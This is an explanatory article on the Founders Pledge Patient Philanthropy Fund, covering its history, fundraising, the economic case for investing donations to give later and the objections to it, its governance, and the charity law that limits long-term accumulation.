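# The Founders Pledge Patient Philanthropy Fund: investing donations now to give later

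## How the Fund began and what it has raised

The Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations and holds them, possibly for decades or centuries, until the people who run it judge that spending them would do unusual good for humanity's long-term future. Advocates call this general approach patient philanthropy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, launched the Fund in October 2021. In November 2026 the Fund held about $3.2 million and had spent nothing apart from a few very small grants.

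Benjamin Franklin tried a version of patient philanthropy in his will. In 1784 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published a parody of Franklin's *Poor Richard's Almanack*, joking that Franklin would want money to grow for hundreds of years and then pay for utopian projects. Franklin thanked him for the suggestion and acted on it. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported that when Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for trusts to help young men take up a craft or trade. The trusts made loans and added the interest to their capital. According to Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, neither city could spend anything for the first 100 years, most of the money had to stay in trust for 200, and after that the cities had to spend it.

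By 1990 Boston had about $4.5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, according to Billy Penn; other accounts put the sums nearer $5 million and $2.3 million. The two cities had started with identical gifts, so the gap came from how each managed its trust. According to Mental Floss, Franklin's restrictions loosened over the twentieth century, which allowed Boston's trust to lend to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, and the end of the trusts' second century brought litigation. About 76% of Boston's money was due to Massachusetts. After splitting its money with Pennsylvania, the city of Philadelphia had about $520,000 to spend.

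### Founders Pledge and the 2020 proposal

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. When they join, members make a legally binding pledge to give a chosen portion of their personal wealth to charity, according to the donation platform EA Funds. They generally pay when their shares turn into cash. The organisation researches charities, recommends some of them and handles the paperwork of giving. It reports having more than 2,050 members, who have pledged over $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion. It also reports that in 2025, $196 million went to the charities and projects it recommends.

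Two ideas led Founders Pledge to create a fund that mostly invests donations to give later. One is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because future people matter and there may be very many of them. The other came from Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute who studied when philanthropists should spend. *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge's launch statement, credits his research with inspiring the organisation's own.

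In January 2020 Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good) for comments on a long-term investment fund for members. Its working title was "Legacy Fund". Hoeijmakers gave three reasons why waiting might beat giving at once:

- Most investors have a pure time preference, meaning that they value a benefit less only because it comes later. They therefore sell claims on the distant future cheaply, and a donor who does not mind waiting can buy them.
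- Markets pay investors extra for bearing risk, and an altruist concerned with the long term may have grounds to price some risks differently from the market.
- Time allows a fund to learn which gifts do the most good.

Against these he set three worries:

- People alive now may be living at one of the most influential times in history, in which case money would do more today than later.
- The fund could suffer expropriation, the loss of its assets through seizure, taxation, legal change or theft. Hoeijmakers also counted existential catastrophe under this heading.
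- Control could pass to people with worse judgement or different aims. A change over time in the aims of those who control a fund, away from what its donors intended, is known as value drift.

He was very unsure about all six, but he thought it more likely than not that a well-governed fund of this kind, if the law allowed one, would be among the best giving opportunities Founders Pledge knew of from a longtermist point of view. He most wanted help from experts in trust, charity and investment law, and after that he wanted criticism. He also asked for precedents to study besides those he already had in mind, which included the Wellcome Trust, the Nobel Foundation and the Islamic endowments called waqfs. He suggested the maximum benefit to all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they exist, as a starting point for the fund's legal purpose. By the launch, Founders Pledge described the aim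 more narrowly, as safeguarding and improving the future of humanity.

A longer report, *Investing to Give*, followed in October 2020 and made the case for investing money now and donating the proceeds later. Founders Pledge then looked for a fund it could recommend to members who accepted the argument, found none, and decided to create one.

### The launch and the four-phase plan

The reference list in EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* entry dates the launch announcement to 27 October 2021, though Founders Pledge has elsewhere given the month as November. Hoeijmakers wrote in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021) that preparation had taken nearly two years. The Fund was set up as a special trust, which in English charity law is property that a charity holds on separate trusts for particular purposes of that charity. The charity was Founders Pledge's UK company, whose legal name was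 Founders for Good until January 2023.

The Fund opened with $1 million. The donors included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ignaz Forstmeier of the software company Personio, Jacintha Baas of Sustainer Homes, Austin Che of Ginkgo Bioworks and Daniel Yu of Sokowatch. Anyone else could contribute through EA Funds, with tax relief in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

Founders Pledge tied the Fund's development to its size. The fullest version of the plan is in Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024):

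| Phase | Size | What Founders Pledge planned |
|---|---|---|
| Fund launch | $1 million | Set up the legal structure, a first management committee and a grant-making policy |
| Early development | $1 million to $10 million | Make first small grants, add one or two committee members, publish updated research |
| Growth to maturity | $10 million to $100 million | Widen the investment strategy, add research partners, prepare for independence |
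| Spin-out | $100 million, or ten years after launch with at least $10 million | Create an independent charity and hire its staff |

When a reader asked where these numbers came from, Hoeijmakers said that such targets "will of course always be somewhat arbitrary". He said early conversations with donors had suggested that $1 million was achievable. He also thought it was enough to make people comfortable adding $100,000 or more each, roughly the gift size he hoped for from members after the launch, and he liked the round number. The $10 million target came out of discussions in Founders Pledge's investment committee. At about that size, a fund can start to buy into private companies, after allowing for transaction costs, risk management and the difficulty of getting access to such deals.

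Hoeijmakers said that a $100 million fund would have every investment option open to it and could pay its own running costs, which Founders Pledge covers for now. He also said it would be more responsibility than the Founders Pledge board would want, and too big a part of the organisation's work to sit sensibly inside it. He wanted the ten-year alternative as a clear commitment that the Fund would leave Founders Pledge at some point.

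### Donations and balance

The Fund has been in the second phase since its launch. Its money was in cash at first. The trustees wrote in Founders for Good's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021) that they held all the charity's funds in cash and had no investment strategy yet. The Fund made its first investment in February 2022. By November 2024, donors had given £1.52 million ($1.97 million), and the holding had grown to an estimated £1.99 million ($2.58 million). Two years later, Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* web page listed a balance of $3,249,320 (£2,406,904).

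In the same post, Founders Pledge also put the Fund's 2024 total at $2 million rather than $2.58 million. The lower figure may be the sterling balance mislabelled as dollars, or the donations without the gains, since both round to two million. Founders Pledge used it to project that the Fund would reach $16 million by 2054 and $128 million by 2084, assuming that money doubles every decade. Starting from $2.58 million, the same assumption gives about $21 million and $165 million.

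Year-by-year donations are harder to establish. The charity's filed accounts carry no separate balance for the Fund, but they do list the UK company's stock-market investments, and these look very much like the Fund's holding. The company had none at the end of 2021. In Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022), the trustees wrote that the Fund had put just under $2 million into an index fund during the year, and the company's purchases of listed investments came to £1.63 million, which is about the same amount. The year-end values then lead smoothly to the figures that Founders Pledge has published for the Fund:

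| Date | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | £1,245,348 | UK company's listed investments |
| 31 December 2023 | £1,734,767 | UK company's listed investments |
| November 2024 | £1.99 million | Founders Pledge's estimate for the Fund |
| 31 December 2024 | £2,056,805 | UK company's listed investments |
| November 2026 | £2,406,904 | Fund's web page |

The 2022 accounts placed the holding among the charity's unrestricted money, which counts against the match because donors' gifts to the Fund are restricted to its purpose. The match is otherwise close enough to estimate roughly when the money came in. In 2022, purchases exceeded sales by £1.24 million. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) lists additions of only £29,716 for the whole of 2024, along with a gain of £292,322 from rising prices. If donors had given £1.52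 million in total by November 2024, that leaves about £250,000 for 2023.

So most of the money probably arrived in the first fourteen months or so, and the Fund was receiving very little in donations by the third year. Donations may not have increased since. Between the end of 2024 and November 2026 the balance rose by 17% in sterling, or around 8.5% a year, which returns from a global share fund could explain without any new gifts. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* puts contributions to its whole programme in that area at $10.8 million for 2025. That sum includes gifts to the Fund, but the organisation does not give a separate figure for them. In June 2026 the latest accounts listed in the Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd* were for 2024.

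None of this reflects a general shortage of donors. In 2024 one non-member gave $40 million to Founders Pledge's Climate Fund, more than twelve times what the Patient Philanthropy Fund has accumulated in five years. The Patient Philanthropy Fund has also lost the endorsement of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income to effective charities. The reason was procedural. According to its *Founders Pledge* entry for the Fund, Giving What We Can now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators it has examined and chosen to rely on. It still passes on donations to the Fund.

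### Whether the Fund can reach its thresholds

In November 2024 Founders Pledge hoped the Fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". Two years later it had about a third of that. To reach $10 million by October 2031, ten years after its launch, the Fund would have to grow by about 26% a year, including donations. In the two years to November 2026 it grew by about 12% a year in dollars, and a little of that growth came from a stronger pound.

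Investment returns alone will not close the gap. Founders Pledge cites an average return of about 7% a year for the US stock market over the past century. At that rate, without donations, the Fund would hold about $4.5 million in October 2031, pass $10 million in the early 2040s, and take about 50 years to reach $100 million. Donors could still put the Fund back on schedule by adding close to $1 million every year from now on. They gave about twice that amount in total over the first three years, including the seed money.

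This projection is slightly too pessimistic because the 7% return is after inflation, while the thresholds are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the Fund's balance would grow by about 10% a year before inflation is taken out, reaching roughly $5.2 million in 2031 and $100 million after about 35 years. The Fund would still be well short in 2031. It would reach the later thresholds sooner, but $100 million would buy much less by then.

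The assumed rate of return matters far more over longer periods. Founders Pledge opened its three-year post with the prospect of multiplying a donation by 750,000, which would take two centuries at 7% a year. Franklin's gift to Boston, a real case of money left for 200 years, grew at half that rate. It was worth about $4,400 at the exchange rate of his day and multiplied about a thousandfold, or some 3.5% a year before inflation. The comparison is rough because his trusts lent to tradesmen instead of buying shares, and he allowed part of the money to be spent after the first century.

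If the Fund holds less than $10 million in 2031, its future status is unclear. The launch statement and the three-year post both make independence after ten years conditional on a balance of at least $10 million. On its current web page, Founders Pledge omits this minimum and says the Fund will become an independent charity "after 10 years or when the balance reaches $100m". Under the $10 million condition, a fund of $5 million would stay inside Founders Pledge, with no later date set for its independence. Under the web page's wording, it would still become independent, at a twentieth of the size Hoeijmakers thought it would need to cover its own costs.

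## The argument for waiting, and the case against it

High investment returns alone do not make waiting worthwhile, because helping people also becomes more expensive over time. Trammell argues that returns should usually outpace that rise in cost because other people are impatient.

### Why patience should pay

*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) sets out the argument, with RPTP standing for "rate of pure time preference". Suppose that investments return 7% a year. Investors who cared equally about their welfare in every year would accept that return only if a given amount of welfare cost 7% more next year than it does now. But most people care a little less about next year. If their rate of pure time preference is 2%, a 7% return implies that the cost of welfare is rising by only about 5%. A donor who cares equally about welfare in every year can therefore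 invest at 7%, give a year later and do about 2% more good. Over a century, that advantage would multiply the good done by between six and seven.

In a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell gave the example of a hundred-year lease on land, which costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone willing to wait a century can in effect buy all the years after that for the remaining 10% of the price.

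The cost of helping some people may rise faster than 7% a year, particularly where poor countries are catching up with rich ones. Trammell accepts that this can be a reason to help them now instead of in a few years, but he thinks such a fast rise cannot last. A donor can also always give the money to ordinary investors, and the cost of improving their welfare rises by only 5% a year in his example. In the interview he worked out that after about 279 years even this would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. By then the investors would be about 250 times richer than now, and the fund about 165,000 times larger. He used the idea only to put a limit on how long catch-up growth could favour giving now, and did not recommend it. The calculation assumes that money keeps improving people's lives, however slightly, at incomes far beyond any yet seen.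 It also gives no extra weight to people who are badly off, and many donors would reject that.

Trammell thought the argument was most likely to fail because people might not have a pure time preference. Some economists explain apparent impatience by the greater uncertainty of later rewards. One reader asked why financial advisers question clients about their risk tolerance but never about their time preference. Trammell called that interesting evidence against his argument, but suggested that advisers learn about impatience indirectly when they ask how much money clients want by age 65. If returns mostly compensate investors for risk, a patient donor has much less of an advantage.

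### How much to spend each year

Taken alone, the argument implies that a donor should invest forever and never give. Trammell replied that such good investment opportunities must end eventually, for instance because someone is about to seize the fund or investors have run out of good projects. Diminishing returns lead to a less extreme conclusion.

If benefits are logarithmic, so that each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount of good, a single funder does best to spend a share of its fund each year equal to its discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is δ, the investment return is r and spending in year t is x(t). An extra dollar spent in year t then brings a benefit proportional to e^(−δt)/x(t), and funding it requires setting aside e^(−rt) dollars today. The funder can gain by moving money between years unless the ratio of benefit to cost is the same in all of them, so spending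 must grow at a rate of r − δ. To grow at that rate and use the whole budget over time, spending has to start at δ times the fund and stay at that share.

If benefits are logarithmic, the investment return does not affect the answer. A higher return allows more spending later, but it also makes each later dollar less useful, and these two effects cancel exactly.

For a funder without pure time preference, the discount rate covers only risks such as human extinction, value drift and expropriation. If those add up to 1% a year, the funder should spend 1% of its assets each year and invest the rest. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell estimated that effective altruism donors were spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought was a little high.

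The result is sensitive to how quickly benefits diminish. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a more general formula for the share to spend each year, (rη − r + δ)/η, and credits it to Trammell and the economist Frank Ramsey. η measures how fast the value of extra spending falls, and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 0.5%, a funder with logarithmic benefits spends 0.5% a year. If η is 1.5, the share rises to 2%. If η is 0.9, it falls to zero and the funder again waits for ever. Nobody knows η precisely enough to distinguish these cases for work on humanity's long-term future.

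### Sharing a cause with an impatient funder

Most causes a patient funder might support also have other funders, who are usually less patient. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* explains that an impatient funder will pay for the best opportunities anyway while it still has money, so a patient funder who pays for them first only saves the other funder some money.

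Trammell (2021) analysed this situation as a game in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. In the simplest versions, the impatient funder does all the early spending and the patient one does all the later spending. How long the patient funder waits depends on both funders' budgets and discount rates. Suppose the budgets are equal, benefits are logarithmic, and the discount rates are 2% and 0.5%. Both funders commit to a schedule at the start, and the patient one takes over at time T.

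Each funder has a budget B. We count all spending in starting money, the amount a funder must set aside at the start to pay for that spending.

1. From T onwards the patient funder is alone and follows the single-funder rule. Its spending begins at 0.005B a year and then falls by 0.5% a year.
2. Before T the impatient funder's spending falls by 2% a year.
3. Total spending cannot jump at T. If it jumped up, the patient funder would do better to begin earlier. If it dropped, the impatient funder would do better to save something for afterwards.
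4. The impatient funder must therefore start at 0.005B × e^(0.02T) a year. Over T years it spends 0.005B × (e^(0.02T) − 1)/0.02, which has to equal its budget B.
5. So e^(0.02T) = 1 + 2/0.5 = 5, and T = ln(5)/0.02, or about 80 years.

This agrees with the pattern Trammell found. His paper also gives impatient funders a "first-mover advantage", and the same example shows how that works. If the impatient funder can commit before the other one chooses, it spends faster, knowing that the patient funder will look after the later years:

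| How the funders decide | Impatient funder's yearly spending at the start | When the patient funder begins |
|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 2% of its budget | At once, with 0.5% of its budget |
| Both commit at the same time | 2.5% | After about 80 years |
| The impatient funder commits first | 3.1% | After about 53 years |

If both funders commit at the same time, the impatient funder's extra 0.5% replaces what the patient funder would otherwise have spent, so the cause initially receives the same amount. If the impatient funder goes first, total spending falls by about half on the day the patient funder takes over.

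The patient funder still gains a great deal by its own standards. In the 80-year case, it does as well as if it had more than eight times the budget and spent at the impatient rate. Trammell found that this kind of advantage typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks towards zero. The wait also gets longer as that share shrinks. In 2020 he put the assets of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, at about $10 billion. If the Patient Philanthropy Fund shared a single cause with a funder of that size, it would wait about 470 years at the same discount rates.

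All of this depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that both funders care about total spending on one cause, whoever pays, and that each has a fixed budget and can choose only when to spend it. It also assumes that discount rates stay constant and that no year offers unusually good opportunities. The assumption of fixed budgets matters most, because a real donor who saw a large patient fund building up might give less to the cause altogether. The patient funder would then be discouraging some of the early spending it relies on.

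An earlier paper, Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), assumes that costs and returns can vary over time and that the patient funder can subsidise later spending by its partners. Under these assumptions, too, the funder often does best to invest everything until it can afford those subsidies. Trammell concluded that under standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

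### The ten-year estimate

Founders Pledge treated other people's impatience as a separate, theoretical argument and made its main estimate in another way. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) imagines a member called Mary with $1 million, who can give now or invest in a stock-market index fund for ten years and then give. The model compares the expected good from the two choices:

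impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money will still go to high-impact work after ten years. Change in cost-effectiveness compares the best opportunities Founders Pledge could find and fund in ten years with the best it can find now. A ratio above 1 favours waiting.

| Aim | Average impact ratio | Chance that waiting does more good |
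|---|---|---|
| Long-term future | 9 | 70% |
| People alive now | 2.1 | 50% |
| Animals, in the near term | 4.2 | 60% |

For the long-term future, the 90% interval runs from waiting doing 0.1 times as much good as giving now to almost 40 times as much. The average of 9 is a poor guide to the result Mary is likely to get. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fits these results fairly well. With the same 90% interval, such a curve has a median of about 2 and an average of about 10. More than half of that average comes from the best 5% of outcomes, in which waiting does over 40 times as much good.

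A median of 2 is about what stock market returns would produce. Founders Pledge says an investor could typically double their money in a decade before inflation, and it calls financial returns the main reason waiting does better in most cases. At 3% annual inflation, the money's purchasing power would rise by only about half.

The very good outcomes depend on exogenous learning, knowledge about where to give that accumulates over time whether or not the donor gives now. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected it to raise cost-effectiveness more than anything else over the decade, and many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold increase from it. Exogenous learning also helps explain the lower figures for people alive now, since researchers have studied global poverty for much longer and probably have less left to discover.

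The high estimate comes largely from expert guesses about future discoveries. Founders Pledge acknowledges that the experts disagreed, that its survey had important limitations in method and sample, and that growing competition from other funders could plausibly outweigh the benefits of learning. It also says that it cannot confidently claim that investing does more good than giving today. It recommended that members consider investing as part of their philanthropy, but this advice becomes less reliable for budgets above $100 million, because a funder of that size starts to change which opportunities remain for everyone else.

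The model leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that an actual fund can choose when to give, while Mary has to give after exactly ten years. Investing has option value because it keeps every later option open, which giving now does not. A fund could "watch then pounce", as the report calls it, on rare opportunities even if typical ones were getting worse. It could also use the time to learn more about when to give. A ratio below 1 at ten years would therefore not show that giving now is best, because some other date might still be better than today.

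In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objects that none of this requires a special fund. Donors can keep their own money invested until they need it, and foundations that give continually can redirect their spending in an emergency. A commenter called Jason replied that donors who keep their money have not irrevocably committed it to charity, and that big foundations may not move quickly. His reply gives some support to a dedicated fund, but only if the fund is quicker than those foundations.

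### Giving that works like an investment

The ten-year model also leaves out investment-like giving, the strongest competitor to the stock market. This means donating now in ways that mainly make more money or people available for good causes later. One example is persuading a like-minded person to invest to give when they would otherwise not have given at all. Founders Pledge thinks that such giving could match or beat financial returns even over long periods, because the people and money it brings in can also go to whichever causes look best as donors learn more. The ratio of 9 therefore compares investing with only some of the ways to give now.

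A dollar invested at 7% a year roughly doubles in a decade. To match that, a dollar spent on outreach would have to bring in two dollars of equally well-directed giving by then, not counting what the new donors would have given anyway. That seems achievable for a good project, but harder to repeat decade after decade.

When Founders Pledge posted *Investing to Give* on EA Forum, one commenter said this was their main reason for being unsure whether to invest. Another suggested that improving the lives of the global poor also has compounding effects. Founders Pledge replied that its model already covers most such knock-on effects. It counts giving as investment-like only if the gains can later go to whatever looks best at the time. For example, a child who survives malaria may grow up to enrich a whole village, but nobody can redirect that gain to another cause.

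Trammell largely accepts that movement building can compete with saving. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he described some kinds of movement building as a form of investment and said he would be happy to see a new donor fund them instead of saving. He wanted outreach to pass on the full argument, so that recruits also put their money into a long-term fund or more outreach of the same kind. Otherwise the growth stops after one round. Research into priorities raises a similar issue. It may progress whether or not one small donor contributes, but someone has to pay for it, and if every donor waited for the results, there would be fewer results.

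### Giving to the poor now or in a century

Bouchard's two main arguments concern global poverty. The first is that recipients would rationally prefer to have the money now. Suppose a donor gives $10 billion to people in poverty through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers. The recipients could put it in an index fund themselves and, at 7% a year, would collectively own $8.68 trillion after a century. If the donor invested the money and handed it over then, the recipients would get the same sum but have no control of it in the meantime. If they would choose to spend it on food or medicine instead, Bouchard says, that is probably because spending helps them more.

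One commenter, groundsloth, answered that most of the people a patient donor hopes to help do not exist yet, and that money given to their great-grandparents would partly be spent on other things before it reached them. Another, David T, pointed out that poor people often have better investments available than shares, and cited trials in which a lasting tin roof returned at least 19% a year. Trammell's case depends on returns set by the impatience of people who buy shares, and it is much weaker if the recipients could earn more than the fund does.

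The second argument is that saving a life could cost far more in the future. Bouchard uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved, so $10 billion given now would save at least 1,818,000 lives. Bouchard then assumes that in a century the poorest countries will be as rich as the United States is today and that saving a life there will cost $7.5 million. The $8.68 trillion would then save 1,157,000 lives, or 36% fewer.

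This result is sensitive to the assumed investment return and cost of saving a life. That cost rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the 7% return. If the return were slightly above 7.5%, or if saving a life in 2126 cost less than about $4.8 million, waiting would save more lives. But *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* puts the long-run return on global shares at 5.2% a year after inflation. At that rate, the donor would save only about 212,000 lives by waiting.

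For cash transfers, the same post gives a simpler test. If benefits are logarithmic, waiting does more good as long as returns exceed the income growth of the poorest people, estimated in the post at 2.62% a year. That gives waiting an advantage of about 2.6 percentage points. But GiveWell sometimes assumes that benefits diminish faster (η = 1.59), which cuts the advantage for a small donor to about 1 point. A 1% yearly risk of losing the fund would cancel that remaining advantage.

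On 29 December 2025, Trammell replied under Bouchard's post that it did not address his argument. He assumes that people discount their own future or care too little about their descendants. He wrote that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, "which is to be more patient than they ...". He added that giving now could still be better than waiting 100 years in particular. His argument implies only that some later date is probably better than now, at least until patient funders provide a large share of the money.

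Bouchard expects the cost of saving a life to rise more slowly once poor countries have caught up. On his numbers, if it rose by 2% a year after 2126 while the fund kept earning 7%, waiting would overtake giving now within about ten years.

Trammell's reply answers the calculation but gives a real fund little guidance. Almost any evidence that waiting has been a mistake so far is compatible with there being a better time to give later, and the fund has to survive until then. The reply also assumes that a donor may override recipients' wishes on the grounds that they undervalue their own future. That is easier to defend on behalf of people not yet born than for a parent who needs money this year. When Bouchard raised practical worries, including whether governments would ban such funds, Trammell said that they probably did not outweigh his central point, but added that "they might."

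These calculations apply only indirectly to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future rather than buy bed nets. GiveWell can estimate what it costs to save a life this year, but nobody has a comparable estimate for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. Neither side can therefore show whether the cost of reducing that risk has been rising faster or slower than the stock market.

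## How the money is invested and protected

Donations to the Fund go to Founders Pledge's UK charity, which holds them in the special trust and buys units in the Vanguard FTSE Global All Cap Index Fund. Founders Pledge chose this index fund, which holds company shares from around the world, in 2021 on the advice of its Investment Committee. Founders Pledge pays the running costs until the Fund becomes independent, so all of each donation is invested, though Vanguard charges a small fee.

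Shares are better suited to a very long wait than to an emergency. The committee could sell the units quickly, but a war or pandemic bad enough to justify a large grant might well lower share prices first. The Charity Commission for England and Wales gives ordinary charities similar guidance in *Charity reserves*, which notes that shares offer higher returns than cash with a greater risk of loss, and that trustees should consider how soon they may need the money.

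Once the Fund reaches $10 million, Founders Pledge plans to add actively managed investments and some that also serve the Fund's mission. When Hoeijmakers explained this threshold, he had in mind stakes in private companies, which might earn more but can take years to sell. In its 2020 report, Founders Pledge also considered venture capital and investing with borrowed money, but it warned that many countries restrict risky investments by nonprofits, which could make it hard to put much of a charitable fund into either.

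### Who controls the Fund

The Management Committee decides on grants. It had four members at the launch, and Eva Vivalt had become the fifth by November 2024. The Fund's web page lists outdated jobs for some members. For example, it has Trammell at the Global Priorities Institute, while Forethought's *Philip Trammell* page lists him at Epoch AI, a research group, and at Stanford. The jobs below are the most recent ones that Founders Pledge or Forethought gives.

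| Member | Post | Connection with the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Eva Vivalt | Economist at the University of Toronto; director of the Global Priorities Institute (2024) | Joined after the launch |
| Luke Ding | Investor and philanthropist, formerly at Brevan Howard and Merrill Lynch | Sits on the Founders Pledge board |
| Max Daniel | Senior program associate at Open Philanthropy (2024) | Contributed to the 2020 report |
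| Philip Trammell | Economist at Epoch AI and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab | His research inspired the Fund |
| Sjir Hoeijmakers | Chief executive of Giving What We Can (2024) | Led the work of creating the Fund |

The committee members understand the Fund's purpose well. But they come from one small community, and two of them developed the ideas they now apply, so the committee may be slow to notice if the whole strategy is mistaken.

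Hoeijmakers's launch post, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, referred readers to the website for the governance structure, but the Fund's current page has only the members' biographies. Founders Pledge does not explain there who appoints the members, how long they serve, how they can be removed, or whether its board can overrule a grant. The page also lacks the trust's governing document, so donors cannot check the trust's exact purposes and powers there.

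While the Fund sits inside Founders Pledge, charity law suggests that the final say belongs to the charity's governing body, presumably the Founders Pledge board. According to the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee*, every properly appointed member of a charity's governing body is legally a trustee, whatever their title, and all of them share responsibility equally. Hoeijmakers's remark that a $100 million fund would be more responsibility than the board would want also suggests that the board is responsible for the Fund. The board may leave every grant decision to the committee in practice, but it would still be accountable for a bad grant.

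If the fund became independent, this responsibility would pass to the governing body of a new charity. If the committee became that body, its members would take on the legal duties of trustees, and the Founders Pledge board could no longer overrule them. They would also have to find the money for staff and running costs. The Founders Pledge web page omits the $10 million minimum for independence. If Founders Pledge meant to drop that minimum, the fund could become independent in 2031 at any size.

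### Guarding against value drift

In 2020, Hoeijmakers proposed keeping the Fund's aim fixed while letting its methods change. The Fund would have a legally binding moral objective that did not mention investing, so later trustees could stop investing if it no longer made sense. Carefully chosen trustees would protect the objective, update the strategy and pass both on to their successors through a sound process.

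Founders Pledge adopted some of this. The Fund has a stated objective, a strategy that can change and a first committee whose members believe in its purpose. Founders Pledge does not describe a succession process on the Fund's page.

In its 2020 report, Founders Pledge wrote that a well-designed fund could mostly mitigate value drift and loss of ownership. It suggested legally requiring the fund to give its money to charity and legally separating the fund from Founders Pledge. The requirement would stop a future committee from keeping the money, but it would do little to preserve donors' aims. A committee that had lost interest in humanity's long-term future could meet the requirement by giving everything to an opera house. The legal separation has not happened yet.

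The special trust should protect donors better than a general duty to give to charity, because the charity must use the money for the trust's own purposes. How much better depends on the wording, and a future committee might interpret a phrase as broad as "safeguard the future of humanity" to cover many schools and hospitals. The 2022 accounts also appear to list the holding as unrestricted money, which casts further doubt on the protection.

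Tighter wording would make it harder for the committee to act on what it learns. The 2020 draft objective covered all sentient beings, so later trustees could have spent the money on animals if they concluded that animals mattered most. The adopted objective makes that much harder to justify. This guards against drift if the trustees are wrong about animals, but it also makes the objective's mistake hard to correct if they are right.

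Islamic waqfs show what can happen when founders bind their successors very tightly. Kuran explains in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* that a waqf's manager was supposed to obey the founder's instructions to the letter. In practice people often got around them, which gradually damaged the legitimacy of the whole system. Founders therefore lost some control anyway, while their successors had to rely on legally doubtful workarounds that were a poor substitute for the options open to a corporation.

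Living donors may restrain a fund's managers in ways that documents cannot. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, uses tax returns and donor records to study American private foundations. It reports that the ratio of administrative expenses to grants rises by about 12% as soon as a foundation's last living donor dies. That is a modest increase, roughly from 10 cents per dollar granted to 11. Founders Pledge currently pays the Patient Philanthropy Fund's overheads, and higher overheads do not necessarily mean that a foundation's aims have changed. But the fund is meant to outlive all its present donors, and it will then depend on the rules they leave behind.

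### What the law allows

England, where the Fund is based, and the United States both restrict some ways of holding charitable money for a long time and permit others. According to Bouchard, the philosopher David Thorstad has said that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. As reported, that claim is too strong for these two countries.

English charities face no minimum yearly payout, as the community foundation Heart of Bucks explains in its advice on charitable trusts. However, they have a general duty to spend income within a reasonable time of receiving it. Trustees can hold some back as reserves if they have a good reason, but the Charity Commission warns that doing so without one might be a breach of trust. Trustees need an express power in the charity's governing document to add income permanently to its capital.

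That power is temporary. Under section 14 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, a charitable trust's power to accumulate income ends 21 years after the first day on which the trustees could use it. From then on they must apply the income to the trust's purposes as if the power had never existed. The official explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe two exceptions:

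- The governing document can instead end the power when the settlor, the person who set up the trust, dies. If there are several settlors, it can name one of them. A trust tied to the life of a 30-year-old could accumulate income for half a century or more.
- The limit does not apply where a court or the Charity Commission made the provision.

Non-charitable trusts now have more freedom to accumulate income than charitable ones. Those created since April 2010 can do so for as long as they last, according to the *Trusts, Settlements and Estates Manual* that HMRC, the UK tax authority, writes for its staff.

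The 21-year limit applies to income, such as dividends, so trustees do not have to sell shares that have risen in value. Donors can also give money as expendable endowment, which is capital that trustees have the power to spend but no duty to spend until they use that power. A fund of such gifts could hold its capital for centuries.

If the Fund has had an ordinary power to accumulate since its launch, that power will end in October 2042. If its shares return 7% a year, including 2% in dividends, the trustees would then have to spend the dividends, and the capital would grow by about 5% a year. Over a century from the launch, a donation would grow about 195-fold instead of 868-fold. The dividends would have paid for charitable work in the meantime, but at 2% a year the Fund would be spending faster than a patient funder with a discount rate of 0.5% or 1% should under Trammell's formula.

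Independence might remove the limit. Section 14 covers property that an instrument places on trust for charitable purposes, but a charitable company can own property outright. So the new charity's legal form could matter more to a patient donor than when it separates.

American law is much stricter about private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family. According to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary of the tax code, the amount a foundation must distribute each year starts from 5% of the net value of the assets it does not use directly for its charitable work. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that distributes too little owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of being notified. A foundation can set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months,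 which is far too short for patient philanthropy.

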